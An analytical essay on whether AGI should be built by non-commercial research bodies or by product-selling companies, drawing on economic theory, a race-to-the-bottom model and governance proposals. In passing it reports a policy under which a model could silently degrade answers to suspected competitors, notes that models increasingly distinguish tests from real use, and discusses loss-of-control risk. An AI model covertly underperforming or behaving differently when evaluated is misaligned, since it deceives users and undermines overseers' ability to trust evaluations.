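# Should AGI be built by non-commercial research bodies or by companies that sell products?

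## What the choice is and who stands where

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. A few large companies are trying to build one, funded by investors and by selling access to their existing models. Critics argue that a technology with such wide consequences belongs in non-commercial research bodies, meaning charities, universities, public laboratories or intergovernmental projects that do not depend on selling AI, and that everyone should share in the results. The companies' defenders reply that selling products pays for the computers, brings the benefits to ordinary people and exposes faults while there is still time to fix them.

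Twenty years ago hardly anyone would have asked this question, because AI was mainly an academic subject. The phrase "artificial general intelligence" dates from 1997. According to the AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology*, it set the idea apart from the expert systems of the time, which followed hand-written rules and worked only in narrow applications. Interest in the idea revived in the 2010s, this time among companies, and research moved to industry over roughly the same period. Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry in AI research?* reports that companies built 11% of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96% in 2021, and that they hired nearly 70% of people with new AI doctorates in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. Universities lacked the data, staff and computers to keep up.

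### Basic terms

The dispute depends partly on how AGI is defined. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes AGI as a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, defines it in more commercial terms, as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* treats that wording as a clue to motive, since a company will pay far more to replace a worker than to give the worker a better tool. OpenAI's definition is also easier to claim to have met. When the company released its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said it was not unreasonable to feel that the "AGI era" had begun, according to Asianet Newsable's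 *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra As AI Race Intensifies*. If he is right, companies that sell products have already built AGI or come very close, though the question is still open under the stricter definition.

A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability reached so far. Developers train it by adjusting its numerical parameters (its "weights") over an immense number of examples. The first stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months and occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers then reward outputs they want and penalise those they do not, so a wish to please customers could most directly affect a model's behaviour at this stage. The largest cost of frontier AI is compute, the computing capacity needed to train, test and run models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, put the cost of developing a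 leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. By July, the computer scientist Andy Konwinski was putting the total cost in the billions.

Deployment means putting a model to use. In commercial deployment, a company offers the model to outsiders as a product, through a subscription, a paid programming interface or a free service with advertising. In internal deployment, the organisation that built the model keeps it for its own use. A laboratory that sells nothing may still rely heavily on its best model for its own research, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* singles out internal use as an area where outsiders know especially little.

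### Four choices that come apart

"Research body or company" sounds like a single decision, but it bundles at least four, and a developer can settle each of them separately.

One question is who owns the developer and for what purpose. Shareholders or a state may own it, or it may be a charity, which can earn a surplus but may not pay it out to owners. These labels are at best a rough guide to a developer's purpose. OpenAI and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, are both companies, but their governance rules in theory put their missions ahead of profit.

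The choice also concerns where the money comes from: customers, advertisers, investors, donors or taxpayers. Ownership does not determine this, since a charity can charge fees and a company can run for years on investors' money.

Developers also differ on whether to sell anything before they reach their goal. Safe Superintelligence, which the former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever founded in 2024, is the clearest example of a company that plans to wait. It promises on its website "one goal and one product", a safe superintelligence (an AI well beyond human intellectual ability), and says that its business model protects safety and progress from short-term commercial pressure. It has reportedly raised $8 billion on those terms. Other new laboratories have also raised money before selling anything. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* cites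 a count by The Economist of 29 new research laboratories that had raised $23 billion between them over two years; fewer than 35% had released anything commercial. Companies that wait still have investors, and by August 2026 some of Safe Superintelligence's backers were reportedly pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model*.

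The last choice is how much to publish. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a seven-step scale. At the first step, no outsider can use the model. The next three steps are access through an app, access through a programming interface, and permission to adapt the model through that interface. At the fifth step, open weights, anyone can download the parameters, run them and alter them. The last two steps add the training data and code, first with restrictions on use and then without. People often call open-weight models "open source", though the data and code usually stay private.

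Developers combine these answers in ways that a simple split between companies and non-commercial bodies would not predict. Meta and the Chinese firm DeepSeek are companies, and they have published the weights of their Llama and R1 models. OpenAI, under a charity's control, released no open-weight model between GPT-2 in 2019 and August 2025. It began as a nonprofit in 2015 and added a for-profit arm in 2019, but maintained, as The Decoder reported, that the nonprofit would keep oversight of AGI development. Safe Superintelligence is a for-profit laboratory that sells nothing while it works toward its goal. So an argument about one of the four choices may prove very little about the other three, which much of the debate overlooks.

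### The case for research bodies

A developer that depends on sales has to satisfy customers and investors, which affects what it builds and how soon it releases it. The AI Now Institute's *AI Generated Business* (2024) describes the business models of OpenAI and its competitors as hastily, even haphazardly, assembled to profit from popular products, cover rising compute bills and placate investors. When several such firms compete, each has a reason to take fewer precautions in order to be first, a pattern known as race dynamics.

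Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, add an argument from history. The founders of OpenAI, and later those of Anthropic, started their laboratories because they feared what corporations such as Google and Meta would do with AI, but Schneier and Sanders argue that both then gave in to the same market incentives. If people with that worry could not resist those incentives, the problem lies in the setting, and better people would not fix it. The argument is strong, but it rests on only two cases. Both laboratories also chose to work at the frontier, where costs are highest, so the need for money may explain as much as the profit motive does.

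The second strand concerns who benefits. A public body could decide what to build by its value to the public, including uses that no customer would pay for. Schneier and Sanders imagine a public developer that takes no advertising money, trains only on properly licensed data and avoids the waste of rival firms' near-identical training runs. Brookings raises the worry that industry will favour systems that replace workers over systems that assist them, because replacement pays better. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, focuses on the scale of the danger. *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* (Bengio, 2025) lists chaos caused by weak actors, concentration of power among strong ones and loss of control to the AI itself. Because these risks are global, he wants the world to manage the technology as a global public good. According to slides from a 2025 talk he gave, AGI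 "cannot be managed solely by market forces and national competition", which leaves room for companies under rules that others set.

Another argument concerns scrutiny. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski compares AI with medicine and aviation, which grew safer because capable people could openly challenge assumptions and find mistakes. "Safety is error correction," he writes, but he says the best scientists can currently reach the frontier only by joining one of a few secretive firms. He cites an Anthropic policy that could silently degrade its model's answers when a user seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic withdrew the policy after researchers protested. Konwinski is bothered less by the policy than by Anthropic's assumption that the decision belonged to it.

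This last strand is an argument for publication and access, whoever the owner is. Outside scientists can examine a company's open-weight model but could not examine a government laboratory's secret one. However, nobody can recall weights once they are released, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that the safeguards on open-weight models are easier to remove and their misuse harder to monitor. It also says that a wider pool of researchers makes it more likely, though not certain, that someone will find harmful flaws. Someone who wants to keep AGI out of commercial hands must therefore still decide whether to release its weights, which can conflict with that aim.

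### The case for products

Konwinski concedes that even a well-funded open commons would not match the budgets of the largest companies. He hopes that scarcity will push researchers towards ideas the companies overlook. But those who favour companies conclude from the same gap that whoever cannot pay for compute will not be at the frontier, and so will have little say over what happens there.

In Friar (2026), *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, OpenAI's finance chief Sarah Friar describes a cycle in which compute produces better models, better models attract users, users bring revenue, and revenue pays for the next round of compute. Between 2023 and 2025, OpenAI's compute, measured by electrical power, grew from 0.2 to about 1.9 gigawatts, while its annualised revenue grew from $2 billion to more than $20 billion. These figures don't show that customers paid for the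 compute, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has written of buying huge amounts of it while revenue was still relatively small. Investors covered the difference. They had a reason to do so, because a growing business is evidence that they will get their money back, and a charity can't offer them equivalent evidence.

Commercial products also bring AI to more people. Friar credits OpenAI's free service, which advertising and commerce support, with driving broad adoption. Sherwood News reads a memo by Altman as defending that arrangement on the grounds that AI can reach as many people as possible only if advertising covers the cost of users who don't pay. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, almost a billion people were using general-purpose AI by the start of 2026. By comparison, publishing a model's weights mostly helps people with the skill and hardware to run them.

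The safety argument for products rests on iterative deployment, which means releasing successive models to the public so that faults and misuse show up while the systems are still limited. The argument has a solid basis, because test results before release do not reliably predict how a model will behave, or how much harm it may do, in real use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this problem as an "evaluation gap". Models have also become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. Millions of users try things that no laboratory would think of, and the developer can watch, correct and release again. A laboratory that keeps its models internal until the end lacks that information and discovers problems when the system is at its most powerful.

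Strictly speaking, this is a reason to release models, not to charge for them. A charity could learn the same lessons by putting its model online for free, but it would still need money for the computers that answer millions of people every day.

Finally, companies claim that competition protects the public. OpenAI's November 2026 statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, argues that commercial competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps to prevent a concentration of power. Konwinski also fears concentration, but sees it in the handful of firms that OpenAI would call a competitive field. Both can be right that concentration is a danger. The same objection would apply to a single public laboratory, perhaps more strongly than to several private ones.

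### Where matters stand in December 2026

The case for products comes mainly from the people who sell them, which is a reason to examine it carefully but doesn't make it wrong. Their opponents want quite different things. Konwinski wants a research commons alongside the companies. Schneier and Sanders would nationalise OpenAI and Anthropic only if investors turn against the two firms, and would then have the new public agencies drop AGI as a goal and work on useful AI. Bengio favours treaties and international collaboration, and others have proposed an intergovernmental laboratory, a "CERN for AI" named after the European particle physics centre. *Keep the Future Human* rejects the choice itself, arguing that if no human institution can reliably control superintelligence, it hardly matters which kind builds it.

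Companies are well ahead, with the strongest public models coming from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In his November 2026 newsletter *AI #195*, Zvi Mowshowitz recommends Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2 for the hardest tasks and notes that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra equals it on one broad index of capability. Anthropic sold shares to the public that same month, in an offering that Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree On Development 'Limits'* called a blockbuster. Schneier and Sanders put the free open-source and Chinese alternatives only a few months behind, but companies make many of those as well. Switzerland, Spain and Singapore run public AI laboratories, but none has a model in the leading group. Supporters of the research model therefore have to argue for an arrangement that nobody has yet tried at the frontier over one that already works,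 though with visible faults.

In its November statement, OpenAI praises commercial competition but also says that caution puts it at a competitive disadvantage. It says that in September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for safety and security work, "at a real competitive cost", and that it increasingly makes such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories hold to comparable standards. The statement's main proposal, which *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) attributes to Altman and Brockman, is that developers should agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes and should prove their safeguards before each step up.

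## What economic theory and race models predict

OpenAI complains that being cautious makes it lose ground. Economists have long studied this kind of problem, in which each firm acts in its own interest and all end up worse off. They have also explained why markets underfund research and when buyers should trust a charity over a company. Most of them were writing about laboratories, nursing homes and prisons, so their arguments apply to AI only if AI resembles those cases in the ways the arguments depend on.

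### Why markets underfund research

Richard Nelson's 1959 paper *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* gave the classic argument that companies fund too little basic research. A company pays for research when it expects to earn back the cost. But a basic discovery is often useful in fields where the company does no business, and other people collect the value there, which economists call a spillover. Suppose a project costs $10 million and would bring $6 million to the company and $20 million to everyone else. The project would benefit society as a whole, but the company will turn it down.

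Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, traced the problem to the nature of knowledge. Research is risky because nobody can predict what it will find, and inventors can't insure themselves against failure because an insured inventor would have less reason to succeed. Large corporations reduce this risk by running many small projects at once. Knowledge is also hard to sell, because buyers can't judge what a piece of information is worth until they have it, and by then they don't need to pay for it. Patents only partly solve these problems. In Arrow's example, someone who discovers that a metal resists heat might charge manufacturers who use it for that reason, but could hardly charge another inventor who hears of the result and starts testing related metals.

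Finally, a discovery costs the same to make whether one person uses it or a million do. Once it exists, the best price for society is the cost of passing it on, which is close to zero. At that price the inventor earns nothing. A company that charges more shuts out people who could have used the discovery. Economists later tried to measure this loss for the human genome. Arrow expected the shortage of investment to be worst in basic research, whose main use is in further research. He concluded that the government, or some other body "not governed by profit-and-loss criteria", would have to fund research.

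That conclusion covers who should pay for the work, but not who should do it. Arrow suggested research contracts with firms and individuals, and institutes that industry, government or philanthropy could finance. He also saw that a contractor has little reason to save money when the government covers its costs. C. J. Hitch, in a comment printed with Arrow's paper, described how the development of military aircraft had changed. Before the Second World War, companies built prototypes with their own money and the winner got the production contract. Once a new aircraft or missile cost between $0.5 billion and $2 billion to develop, no company could take that risk. The government then chose from drawings and paid the development costs, and it tended to favour whichever company made the most optimistic promises.

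In the same paper, Arrow showed that a monopolist has less to gain from a major invention than a newcomer does, because the monopolist's new profits replace its old ones. A monopolist that already earns $100 million a year would gain only $30 million a year from an invention that raised its profits to $130 million, while a newcomer who took over the market would gain the full $130 million. Anyone who wants AGI soon should therefore prefer several laboratories to one. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast might see the monopolist's weaker incentive as an advantage.

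Subsidy isn't the only remedy for spillovers. Garber and Romer, in *Evaluating the federal role in financing health-related research*, also discuss stronger property rights, which would let companies keep more of the value of what they find. That remedy supports development by companies.

Nelson later revised his view. In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"* (Nelson, 2006), he still holds that scientific findings should be public, because progress needs many minds trying competing ideas. In his 1959 paper, he had preferred universities and public laboratories to business laboratories because they were more willing to publish. He had also assumed that basic research is done with little thought of practical use, but his study of the transistor changed his mind. The transistor came from Bell Laboratories, which belonged to a telephone company. It worked, though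 not in the way its makers had predicted, and trying to explain why led William Shockley to new physics and a Nobel Prize. Nelson puts computer science among the fields where people seek deep understanding with practical problems in view. He also came to dislike explaining public research purely as a response to market failure, since we learn little about how one institution works from the weakness of another.

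The argument requires that knowledge leaks to others and that the developer can't charge them for it, which is only partly true of AI. Methods do leak, through publications and through staff who change employers, as Arrow would have expected. But a company can keep a trained model's weights on its own computers and sell only the answers. Customers can then try the product before they pay without ever possessing the information behind it, which avoids much of Arrow's selling problem and helps explain why investors have put so much into frontier models. Private research is common in any case. The forum post *R&D is a Huge Externality* puts private R&D spending at $463 billion a year and public spending at $138 billion, though it argues that the total is still too low.

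Underinvestment in AI is more likely in work that mainly benefits rivals and bystanders, such as safety methods that every laboratory could copy or applications for people who can't pay. Economic theory gives good reason to fund that work publicly, but much less reason to move frontier development out of companies.

### Why a charity's promise can be easier to believe

Sometimes buyers can't tell what they have bought, a problem the legal scholar Henry Hansmann called "contract failure" in *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980). A donor who pays a relief agency to feed people abroad will never see the meals, and a family that pays for a nursing home sees only a little of the care. The owner of a company selling such services can deliver less than he promised and keep the difference. A nonprofit's managers gain much less by cheating because it can't pay its surplus to owners, a rule known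 as the non-distribution constraint. Buyers know this, so they find a nonprofit's promises easier to believe. Hansmann also noted that a nonprofit raises capital slowly because it can't sell shares, and that its managers have less reason to keep expenses down.

Edward Glaeser and Andrei Shleifer (2001) turned the idea into a model in *Not-for-Profit Entrepreneurs*. An entrepreneur agrees on a price with her customers and then chooses the quality, which no court can verify. Cutting quality saves money but troubles her conscience or hurts her reputation. If she runs a company, she keeps all the savings as cash, but if she runs a nonprofit, she can take them only as perquisites, such as shorter hours or a nicer office, which she values less.

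Suppose skipping a check would save a founder's organization $100 but cause her $70 worth of discomfort. If she owns a company, she keeps the $100 and comes out $30 ahead by skipping the check. If she heads a nonprofit, she can take the savings only as perks, which are worth 60 cents on the dollar to her. Skipping the check would leave her $10 worse off, so she carries it out. Customers foresee this and pay the nonprofit more. If the higher price makes up for the cash she gives up, even an entirely selfish founder will choose the nonprofit form, simply to commit herself to carrying out the check.

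An entrepreneur who felt no discomfort would skip the check in either case. The constraint only weakens the temptation, and something else has to outweigh what remains. A charity can also legally spend its surplus on chips. Researchers whose ambition is to build the most powerful model first may value a dollar saved on testing and spent on compute nearly as much as a dollar of personal income, and their charity then has almost as much reason to cut testing as a company does. A public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose, gives even less assurance that testing won't be cut, because its owners may still collect what it saves.

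AI does seem to have the kind of quality the theory requires, one that is hidden from customers. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three worked at OpenAI, compares AI to aviation software, whose safety passengers can't evaluate for themselves. Neural networks are harder still to evaluate, since even specialists struggle to explain their decisions. Customers can judge fairly well whether a model writes good code, but not how likely it is to fail badly.

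So the theory of nonprofits applies to AI's safety more than to its usefulness, and only if customers will pay extra for safety. They may not if the likely victims are strangers. Donors who care about strangers would then have to provide the money, and a laboratory that relied on them would face the shortage of capital that Hansmann described.

### What owners cut when a contract has gaps

*The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) compares private and state ownership. Its main example is a prison, which a government can run itself or hire a company to run. A contract can specify the number of cells and the standard of meals, but not how well the guards keep their tempers. The person in charge can look for savings and improvements, and ownership determines whose permission he needs to act on them.

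A private contractor can cut costs without permission in any way the contract doesn't forbid, and he keeps all the savings. Since he ignores the harm this does to quality, he puts too much effort into cutting costs. To get paid for an improvement, he has to ask the government for a higher price and share the gain, so he invests less in improvements than would be ideal. A public manager needs approval for both kinds of change. The government could also replace him and still use much of his idea, so he gets a smaller share of any gain and puts less effort into both.

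If a prison contractor can save $10 million through a change that does $15 million of damage the contract doesn't cover, it will make the change. A government that owned the prison would refuse. If the change did only $2 million of damage, it would be worth making. The contractor would still make it, but a public manager might never have looked for it.

Public ownership is therefore better when cost-cutting can do severe damage that no contract can prevent and improvements matter little. Private ownership is better when improvements matter a great deal, or when contracts or competition can limit the damage. Corruption in awarding contracts strengthens the case for public ownership, while patronage and powerful unions within government weaken it. For prisons, the three economists worried about poorly trained guards and violence, and they found the case for private ownership weakest in maximum-security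 prisons.

Both factors matter a great deal for AI. A law can require a test before release, but it can hardly specify how seriously researchers should follow up a strange result, and the damage from a lapse might be enormous. Improvements could matter just as much, and they include new safety methods, which a public manager would have less reason to look for. The theory favours public ownership of AGI if safety depends mostly on restraint, and private ownership if it depends mostly on invention. The case for public ownership also assumes that the government would refuse dangerous cost-cutting, but a government that feared a foreign rival might approve or even demand it.

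### A model of the race

The discussion so far has assumed a developer with no rivals. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) centres on rivalry between developers. It first appeared as an Oxford report, and a journal published it in 2016. Its model is simple enough to work through by hand.

In one race model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. When µ is large, capability decides the race, so a team gains little by skimping on safety.

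Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with *e* = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that nobody knows how capable any team is, their own included. If a team lowers its safety slightly, its chance of winning rises by the size of the cut divided by µ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. On the other side, the team would have won one time in *n* anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk for nothing. The teams stop cutting where gain and loss balance:

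*s* = µ / (*e* × *n*)

If the formula gives 1 or more, they choose total safety. The risk of disaster is 1 − *s*.

For two teams with µ = 1 and *e* = 1, the formula gives *s* = 0.5, so the race ends in disaster half the time. If both teams start at total safety, each wins half the time, for an expected value of 0.5. If one team cuts its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 59.5% and its expected value to 0.595 × 0.9, or about 0.536. So it makes the cut and its rival follows, until both are at 0.5. Each team's expected value is then 0.25, half what it was at the start, and its chance of winning is still 50%. Neither team cuts further, because going to 0.4 would lower its expected value to 0.595 × 0.4, or 0.238.

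If enmity is halved and both teams choose total safety, each expects a payoff of 0.75, because it gets half the value even when it loses. A team that cut its safety to 0.9 would lower its expected payoff to about 0.738, so neither team cuts and the risk is zero. But with five teams at full enmity, the risk reaches 80%.

The model's surprise concerns information. Armstrong and colleagues also solved it for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their equations give these risks of disaster when µ = 1:

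| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to catch up, and a leader that can see a rival close behind drops precautions to stay ahead.

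These equations don't include the profit motive. Enmity measures how much a team minds losing, whatever its reason. A company may have *e* = 1 because the loser earns nothing, and a charity may have *e* = 1 because it believes its rival would use AGI to oppress people. Both will then cut safety equally. Altruism helps only if the team also has some trust in the other side. The fear of larger corporations that led to the founding of OpenAI and Anthropic is the kind that raises enmity. A charity that joins the race for this reason also increases *n*, the number of teams, by one.

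Commercial arrangements might lower enmity. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes letting people and governments worldwide, including rivals of the host country, buy shares in AGI companies. A rival who owned part of the winner would have less reason to race. The race model also supports merging teams, because a team with no competitors wins however careful it is and so has no reason to skimp on safety, whether it is a public laboratory or a commercial monopoly.

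These results depend on strong assumptions. The model has one finish line and one prize, and each team chooses its precautions once. Precautions slow a team down but require no money, so the model can't capture a monopolist that skips them to save money. The pressure to skip precautions weakens if being second in AI is nearly as good as being first, or if safety work also makes models more useful. The percentages show which way the risk moves when conditions change, but they aren't forecasts. Only evidence about laboratories' behavior can show whether they have cut safety work under pressure.

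### Why companies might take care anyway

The race model does not include customers, courts or regulators, all of which can punish a company for carelessness. Askell and colleagues write that in most industries, buyers avoid an unsafe product or pay less for it, the maker's reputation suffers, victims sue, and the government may impose burdensome rules. A company that expects to deal with the same customers and regulators for years has good reason to avoid these consequences. Its staff also care about what their products do, and motives other than profit usually encourage more care.

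Drug companies, like AI companies, gain by reaching the market early, yet they don't race to the bottom on safety. The most plausible explanation, according to Askell and colleagues, is that regulation, liability and market pressure have together raised the "bottom" to a level that most people accept. Drug companies are as commercial as any AI laboratory, so if outside rules can hold them to a tolerable standard, similar rules might do the same for AI laboratories without a change of owner.

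Each of these pressures is weaker in AI. Customers who can't assess a model's safety can learn from its failures, but this works poorly when the failures are irreversible. The company may not know how safe its model is either, so it may underinvest in safety out of honest overconfidence. Many of the victims are not customers. When a court buys a biased tool for deciding who stays in jail before trial, the tool harms the accused. Liability is also limited because a company can't pay out more than it has, so a disaster that would bankrupt it several times over deters it no more than one that would bankrupt it once. Regulators need to understand the technology in detail, and companies can avoid regulation by moving to another country.

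Competition then weakens whatever incentive for safety remains. A company certain to be first would invest in safety as far as the market and the law reward it. With a rival close behind, time spent on the same precautions could lose it the lead. Askell and colleagues call this a collective action problem, in which all the companies might prefer that everyone took more care, yet none wants to go first. They suggest that cooperation is more likely when developers trust each other, share the gains of success and the losses of failure, gain little by cheating, and lose little when others cheat. They don't list a developer's legal form, but it could affect several of these conditions.

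Being first may also be less valuable than the race model assumes. Later entrants can copy the leader's research and learn more about the market before they commit, and some economists think these advantages often outweigh those of being first. AI development may also be a continuing effort to stay ahead, with no finish line. Companies would then compete repeatedly, which makes it easier for them to cooperate.

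Market incentives should therefore work reasonably well for AI failures that show up early, do limited damage and can be traced to a company that can pay for them, such as a chatbot giving bad legal advice. These incentives would do little to prevent a sudden loss of control over a far more capable system, because customers and courts would respond too late. The case for companies that sell products depends on their learning enough from early failures to avoid that kind of failure later.

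### What openness does to access and to the race

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who also co-wrote the race model, examined how much AI developers should publish. He used "openness" mostly to mean the prompt release of code, algorithms and scientific ideas. He found that openness does good in the short term but may be dangerous in the long term.

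In the short term, free release lets more people use existing algorithms at almost no cost, because one person's use of an algorithm leaves no less of it for others. It may also reduce inequality somewhat, although skilled users tend to gain most, as they do from open weights.

Over a somewhat longer period, Arrow's problem returns, because companies that must give their ideas away may invest less in finding new ones. Bostrom doubts that they would stop investing. A company that publishes an idea still has a head start while others work out how to use it. The company may also own something that the idea makes more valuable, as when a software firm gives away a program and sells support for it. Able researchers prefer employers who let them publish, since publishing builds their reputations. On balance, Bostrom thinks a single laboratory's decision to be more open would probably speed up progress,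 but he is unsure whether a rule forcing openness on everyone would.

Bostrom distinguishes two long-term problems with very advanced AI. The control problem is how to make it do what its designers intend, and the political problem is whether those who hold it will use it for the common good. Openness makes control harder, because rivals who share the same algorithms are closer together in the race. If the control system can only be finished once the rest of the AI works, and takes another six months, a developer with a year's lead can finish it and still be ahead. In a tight race, any team that stops to do this work may lose the lead to a less careful one. The same applies if a safe AI runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one.

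In the race model, openness reduces the spread of capability, µ, and increases the number of serious contenders, *n*. Both changes raise the risk when teams don't know their capabilities. But openness also reduces enmity, *e*, if it convinces the losers that they will share in the benefits, so the net effect depends on how far enmity falls. In the two-team example, with µ = 1 and *e* = 1, the risk was 50%. If openness brought in three more teams, enmity would have to fall from 1 to 0.4 to keep the risk at 50%. If it also halved µ, enmity would have to fall to 0.2. These figures only illustrate the formula, but they suggest that enmity would have to fall a great deal to offset the risk added by more teams.

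Openness makes it less likely that one small group will monopolise AGI, and preventing such a monopoly was one of the stated reasons for founding OpenAI. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, noted that many people shared this fear of concentrated power, while AI safety researchers were divided over how open to be. Bostrom accepted the benefit but thought that many independent AI powers might be unable to agree on anything, including how to restrain the most dangerous technologies. From the standpoint of avoiding human extinction, he judged the overall political effect of openness to be probably negative.

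People who care mostly about those alive today have more reason to want openness because it would bring the benefits sooner. In an earlier version of the paper, Bostrom (2016) added that a person gains far more from having some share in a very rich future than from having a large share instead of a small one.

Some kinds of openness do not speed up rivals. Bostrom saw almost no drawback to publishing safety techniques, and he generally welcomed openness about a laboratory's goals and governance. Outsiders may be especially useful for safety work, since developers can more easily fool themselves about whether their AI is safe than about whether it is powerful. Openness about capabilities gives society time to prepare, but in the race model it can also make the competition more dangerous.

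Bostrom's warning about algorithms and code applies to AGI if the leader will need to pause late in development and if publication lets others catch up. The second condition is uncertain, because computing power matters more when everyone has the algorithms. If only a few organisations can afford enough of it, publishing methods will add few serious rivals. Influence would then depend more on existing wealth and political power, which may not be what advocates of openness want.

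Bostrom found that if a laboratory publishes freely now and closes later, when the danger is greater, it defeats one of the main purposes of openness. That purpose is to assure everyone else of a share in advanced AI, and a policy the laboratory can reverse whenever it likes can't do that.

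## Public and international projects compared on paper

A laboratory can abandon a policy of openness more easily than it can cancel a treaty or take back shares it has sold. Most alternative proposals for building AGI therefore give outsiders some legal claim on the project. The proposals differ on who should hold that claim and how much secrecy a safe project needs.

| Design | Members | Money | Control | Secrecy | Release of results |
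|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERN for AI | Several governments, allied or worldwide | Governments | Member states jointly | Hard to keep with international staff | Depends on how much the members keep secret |
| Open research commons | Researchers from many institutions | Public, charitable and company money | Not specified | Little | Mostly open |
| Intelsat-style consortium | Nine founding countries, others can join | Members and investors buy shares | Votes follow shares, with 52% for the US | Founders each hold part of the encrypted weights | Paid access, with a two-thirds vote on major releases |
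| National project | One government | Taxpayers | That government | Military | The government decides |
| Allied partnership | The US, its allies and companies | Governments and companies | The US, after consulting the others | US security agencies | Paid access or licensed bodies |
| Open global investment | Anyone who can buy shares | Investors | Shareholders and the host government | Company security under government rules | Products for sale |

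### Two designs from science

CERN's member governments share the cost of particle accelerators that few of them could afford alone, and its physicists publish what they find. In a CERN for AI, governments would jointly pay for a very large cluster of chips, train frontier models on it and decide together what to do with them. Belfield (2024) models most of the institutions in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* on the control of nuclear energy, and sees one merit in the comparison with CERN. CERN grew one machine at a time, so its members could judge each accelerator before they paid for the next. The members of an AI laboratory could likewise decide whether to pay for each new generation of chips.

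Joint control is harder to arrange. Members could require unanimity, give each state one vote, or give extra votes to larger contributors, as the International Monetary Fund does. Belfield thinks all three rules risk either gridlock or the other members outvoting the United States, which has most of the leading companies.

In his 2025 paper on open global investment, Bostrom worries more about theft. Staff at an AI laboratory modeled on CERN would come from many countries, some perhaps with diplomatic protection, and any of them might leak a model before anyone had made it safe. Physicists at CERN don't face this danger. An AI laboratory could reduce it by working in secret, but it would then lose much of the openness that makes CERN appealing.

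Companies and national projects would continue alongside a CERN for AI unless its members also agreed to ban them. Without a ban, the laboratory would be one more competitor, and Bostrom doubts that any version governments would accept today could take a commanding lead. When he wrote in mid-2025, no government or international organisation was openly running a frontier project. By December 2026, the public laboratories in Switzerland, Spain and Singapore were still not running one.

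Konwinski's research commons would keep CERN's openness and accept a smaller budget than the companies have. He models it on the internet. Telecommunications and computing firms had strong reasons to close the internet off, but Vint Cerf helped develop protocols that let any network connect to any other, and Tim Berners-Lee designed the web so that anyone could build on it. The commons would give researchers from many institutions frontier-scale compute, the best available models and staff to run the machines. Governments, philanthropists and companies would contribute. In July 2026, Konwinski and others at a meeting called Open Frontier resolved to create it.

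His essay argues for the commons but doesn't explain how it would be designed. He rejects "openness at all costs", but gives no rule for results that are too dangerous to publish and doesn't say who would vote on one. The commons would also depend on access to leading models, most of which belong to the companies it is meant to counterbalance. The internet comparison is weakest on cost, since anyone can copy a protocol for almost nothing, while a new frontier model costs billions. The commons looks most promising for safety research, testing and new methods, and least promising as the first builder of AGI.

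### A consortium that pays dividends

Unlike these two designs, Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites, offered investors a return. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, adds Intelsat to the usual comparisons because people will probably use AGI mainly for commercial purposes, as they did satellites.

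The United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded Intelsat in 1964. Members put in capital and paid for their use of the system. In return they got satellite service, a share of the earnings and free access to the project's inventions. COMSAT, a private company that the US government had created for the purpose, managed the network and hired other firms to build the satellites.

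Votes were based on use. The US started with 60.1% and was guaranteed at least 50.5%. But on fourteen kinds of important decision, it also needed the support of members with another 12.5% of the votes, so it had to win over some Europeans. If the members still disagreed after 60 days, the requirement fell to 8.5% for some of these decisions. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5%, so if all three backed the US, Europe could only delay those decisions.

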